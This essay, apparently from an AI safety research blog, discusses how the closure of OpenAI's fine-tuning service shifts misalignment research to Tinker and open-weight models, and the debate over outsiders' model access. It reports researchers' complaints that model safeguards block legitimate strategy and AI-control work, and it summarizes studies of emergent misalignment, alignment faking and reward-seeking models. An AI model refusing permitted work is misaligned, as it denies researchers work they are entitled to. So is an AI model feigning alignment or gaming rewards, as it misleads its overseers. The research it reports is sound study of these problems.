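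Tinker also limits what researchers can test, since customers usually start a job by creating a LoRA client with a rank they choose. A researcher could study whether subliminal learning depends on the rank, but would probably need other machines to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

Sacra's investor research report *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure* lists Qwen3, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3.1, gpt-oss and Kimi K2 among the models Tinker supports, and notes that customers can download what they have trained. Since the base models are also public, a researcher can load her download and the base model on another machine and read the activations. If Thinking Machines closed Tinker, she would lose a convenient service but could keep using the models she had downloaded.

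Groups can also share trained models. *Propensities Please* (2026), a study of how to expose models that only pretend to be aligned, used a version of the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning to seek reward. Redwood supplied it as an adapter in Tinker. OpenAI had published the weights of gpt-oss, so it was supporting this kind of work through an open model while it was closing its fine-tuning service.

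OpenAI's fine-tuning service let researchers train closed models without managing GPUs. Tinker also removes the need to manage GPUs, so if that convenience drew researchers to hosted tuning, most of them should be able to continue with similar experiments. Only those who specifically needed GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 lose something Tinker can't replace.

### Different models, mostly the same questions

Papers published since the middle of 2026 suggest that researchers are still studying the same questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) continues the behavioral work on emergent misalignment using eight open-weight models and thirteen training datasets. It argues that a single misalignment rate is too coarse, because two models with the same rate may misbehave in quite different ways. Its benchmark, EMERGE, therefore breaks the result down into separate behaviors. EMERGE counts a bad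 answer only if both the prompt and the answer's content fall outside the subject of the training data, and it doesn't count mere incoherence.

Researchers could have studied this question on models tuned at OpenAI without access to the models' internals. But the benchmark trains every model by the same procedure so that differences in the results come from the data rather than the setup, and OpenAI's undisclosed tuning method would have spoiled that comparison. The researchers therefore had good reason to choose open weights whether or not OpenAI was closing its service.

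*Alignment Forecasting* used both open models tuned on Tinker and closed models tuned through OpenAI's service. A forecaster reads a description of a 1,000-example training set and estimates whether tuning on it will push a particular kind of misbehavior past a threshold. The researchers then tune the model and measure the result with 200 multiple-choice questions. They tried several settings for each open model on Tinker, but for OpenAI's models they fixed the number of epochs at three and left the remaining settings to the service. Part of any difference between GPT-4.1 and Qwen could therefore come from how they were tuned, even though the question was the same for every model.

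This is probably the project on predicting misalignment that MATS lists without naming its models. If so, at least one recent fellowship project fine-tuned closed models as well as open ones.

*Self-Modeling Interventions* also tuned both closed and open models: GPT-4.1 through OpenAI, and Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B with LoRA. Its researchers trained the first stage of each experiment with five random seeds. A follow-up could drop GPT-4.1 and keep the rest of the design, but it would no longer test a closed model that companies had deployed.

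Other recent papers study mechanisms, which OpenAI's service could never have supported. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for a common set of components behind the misbehavior of three models, tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. The models gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts. The paper also measures, for pairs of fixed answers, how much tuning raised the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. This relative probability rose in all 50 main pairs for two models and in 49 for the third. The pairs came from the medical model's answers, which may have made the three models look more alike than they are. Even this measurement is easier with open weights, since it requires the probability of an answer the model did not generate.

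To trace where a tuned behavior arises, *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) swaps values that a model stores for earlier tokens. Its researchers trained models on 12 tasks, three of which used Turner and colleagues' harmful advice to produce emergent misalignment. The July paper that replaced the GPT-4o judge also studies model internals, but it trained some of its models on the original code datasets, which Betley and colleagues first prepared for a fine-tuning service that is no longer available.

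None of this shows that the closure led researchers to study model internals. Turner and colleagues had already made small open models a convenient test case in 2025, and research on mechanisms grew from that work. So far, no paper seems to cite the closure as its reason for changing models. Work that appeared in October may also rest on experiments run in the spring.

The test is also incomplete because established teams had not yet lost access when these papers came out. Newcomers lost it in May, but groups that regularly used their tuned models could keep training new ones throughout 2026. If hosted tuning had mainly attracted beginners, the change should appear first among people who started in the summer of 2026 and couldn't use an experienced group's account. Few of the fellows' projects listed since August involved tuning closed models, which fits that explanation, but there is no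 comparable list from 2024.

Researchers who move from hosted closed models to large open ones may lack the computing power to repeat their runs as often. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* used only one random seed for its 70-billion-parameter models for this reason. Unless a service like Tinker makes the runs cheap enough, these researchers may know less about how much their results vary by chance.

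### The argument over access for outsiders

While OpenAI was closing its fine-tuning service, the main argument among outside researchers was about access to new models rather than fine-tuning. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request (announcement quoted in Willison, 2026). Five days later, Cleo Nardo argued in *Model access for third-parties* that keeping outsiders' access close to that of laboratory employees should be one of the external AI safety community's top priorities for the next six to twelve months.

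The argument is about using AI to speed up research. Suppose the best internal model multiplies a researcher's output by U(T) at time T, and outsiders get models δ months later. Insiders then have an advantage of

U(T) / U(T − δ).

If progress keeps accelerating, insiders' productivity advantage over outsiders grows even when the delay in outsiders' access stays the same. Nardo illustrates this with figures from a forecast by the AI Futures group. In June 2028, the best model multiplies output in software research by 2.8 and a model three months older by about 2, so insiders are 1.4 times as productive. By February 2029, the figures are 84 and 9, and insiders are more than nine times as productive. *Model access for third-parties* warns that these numbers probably exaggerate the gap, because outsiders often work on subjects where AI helps less. The figures also depend on a forecast of very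 fast progress, but the general point assumes only that progress accelerates.

Nardo worries most that companies will never release their best models, then about late releases, safeguards that block legitimate work, prices and usage limits, and finally access to fine-tuning. This ranking is reasonable for someone who wants an AI system to write code or review an argument. That kind of access also recovered quickly after June. By August 3, OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.6 Sol to ordinary customers as the replacement for retired models, while its fine-tuning service continued to shrink.

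One commenter on the post pointed out that studying AI systems takes a different kind of access from using them. Besides tuning and access to internals, the commenter wants to be able to write the beginning of a model's answer and let the model continue. In its retirement notices, OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o. A company that sorts customer emails can test the new model and switch, but a researcher who wants to know why GPT-4o praised Nazis after training on insecure code can't find out by studying a different model.

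The same commenter is moderately hopeful about tuning. The commenter expects AI companies to want to rely less on trusting their own staff, and so to need internal tuning tools that leak little intellectual property and resist misuse. Once a company has built such tools, offering them to a limited number of outsiders should be easier. The commenter concedes that this may not happen. OpenAI's decision gives some reason for doubt, since it closed a working public service that already had screening. Even with secure tools, outsiders would get access only if someone at the company thought their research was worth the trouble.

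Some researchers objected to safeguards in replies to Nardo's post, although Nardo had written that no external safety researchers seemed to be complaining about refusals. One described cybersecurity filters as "a huge issue" for work on AI control. Another, at the research group Forethought, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable fairly often blocked strategy work unrelated to hacking. These researchers were only prompting the models, and those who deliberately train flaws into a model have even more reason to want exemptions.

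Some organizations get models without the usual safeguards. According to one commenter, METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, has disclosed that OpenAI gave it such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol to test before release. Another said that Apollo Research, which does similar work, did not have a version of Claude Fable without its strict filters on AI research. Commenters disagreed about whether evaluators should talk publicly about such arrangements. One thought that silence spares companies from many requests and so makes them more willing to grant access. Another replied that companies can easily refuse requests, and that safety groups should not hold back from raising the problem of access.

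Private arrangements favor organizations that a company already knows. OpenAI's tuning service had been open to anyone who could pay, including people who repeated the experiment of retraining GPT-4o on insecure code and disputed the original study's conclusions.
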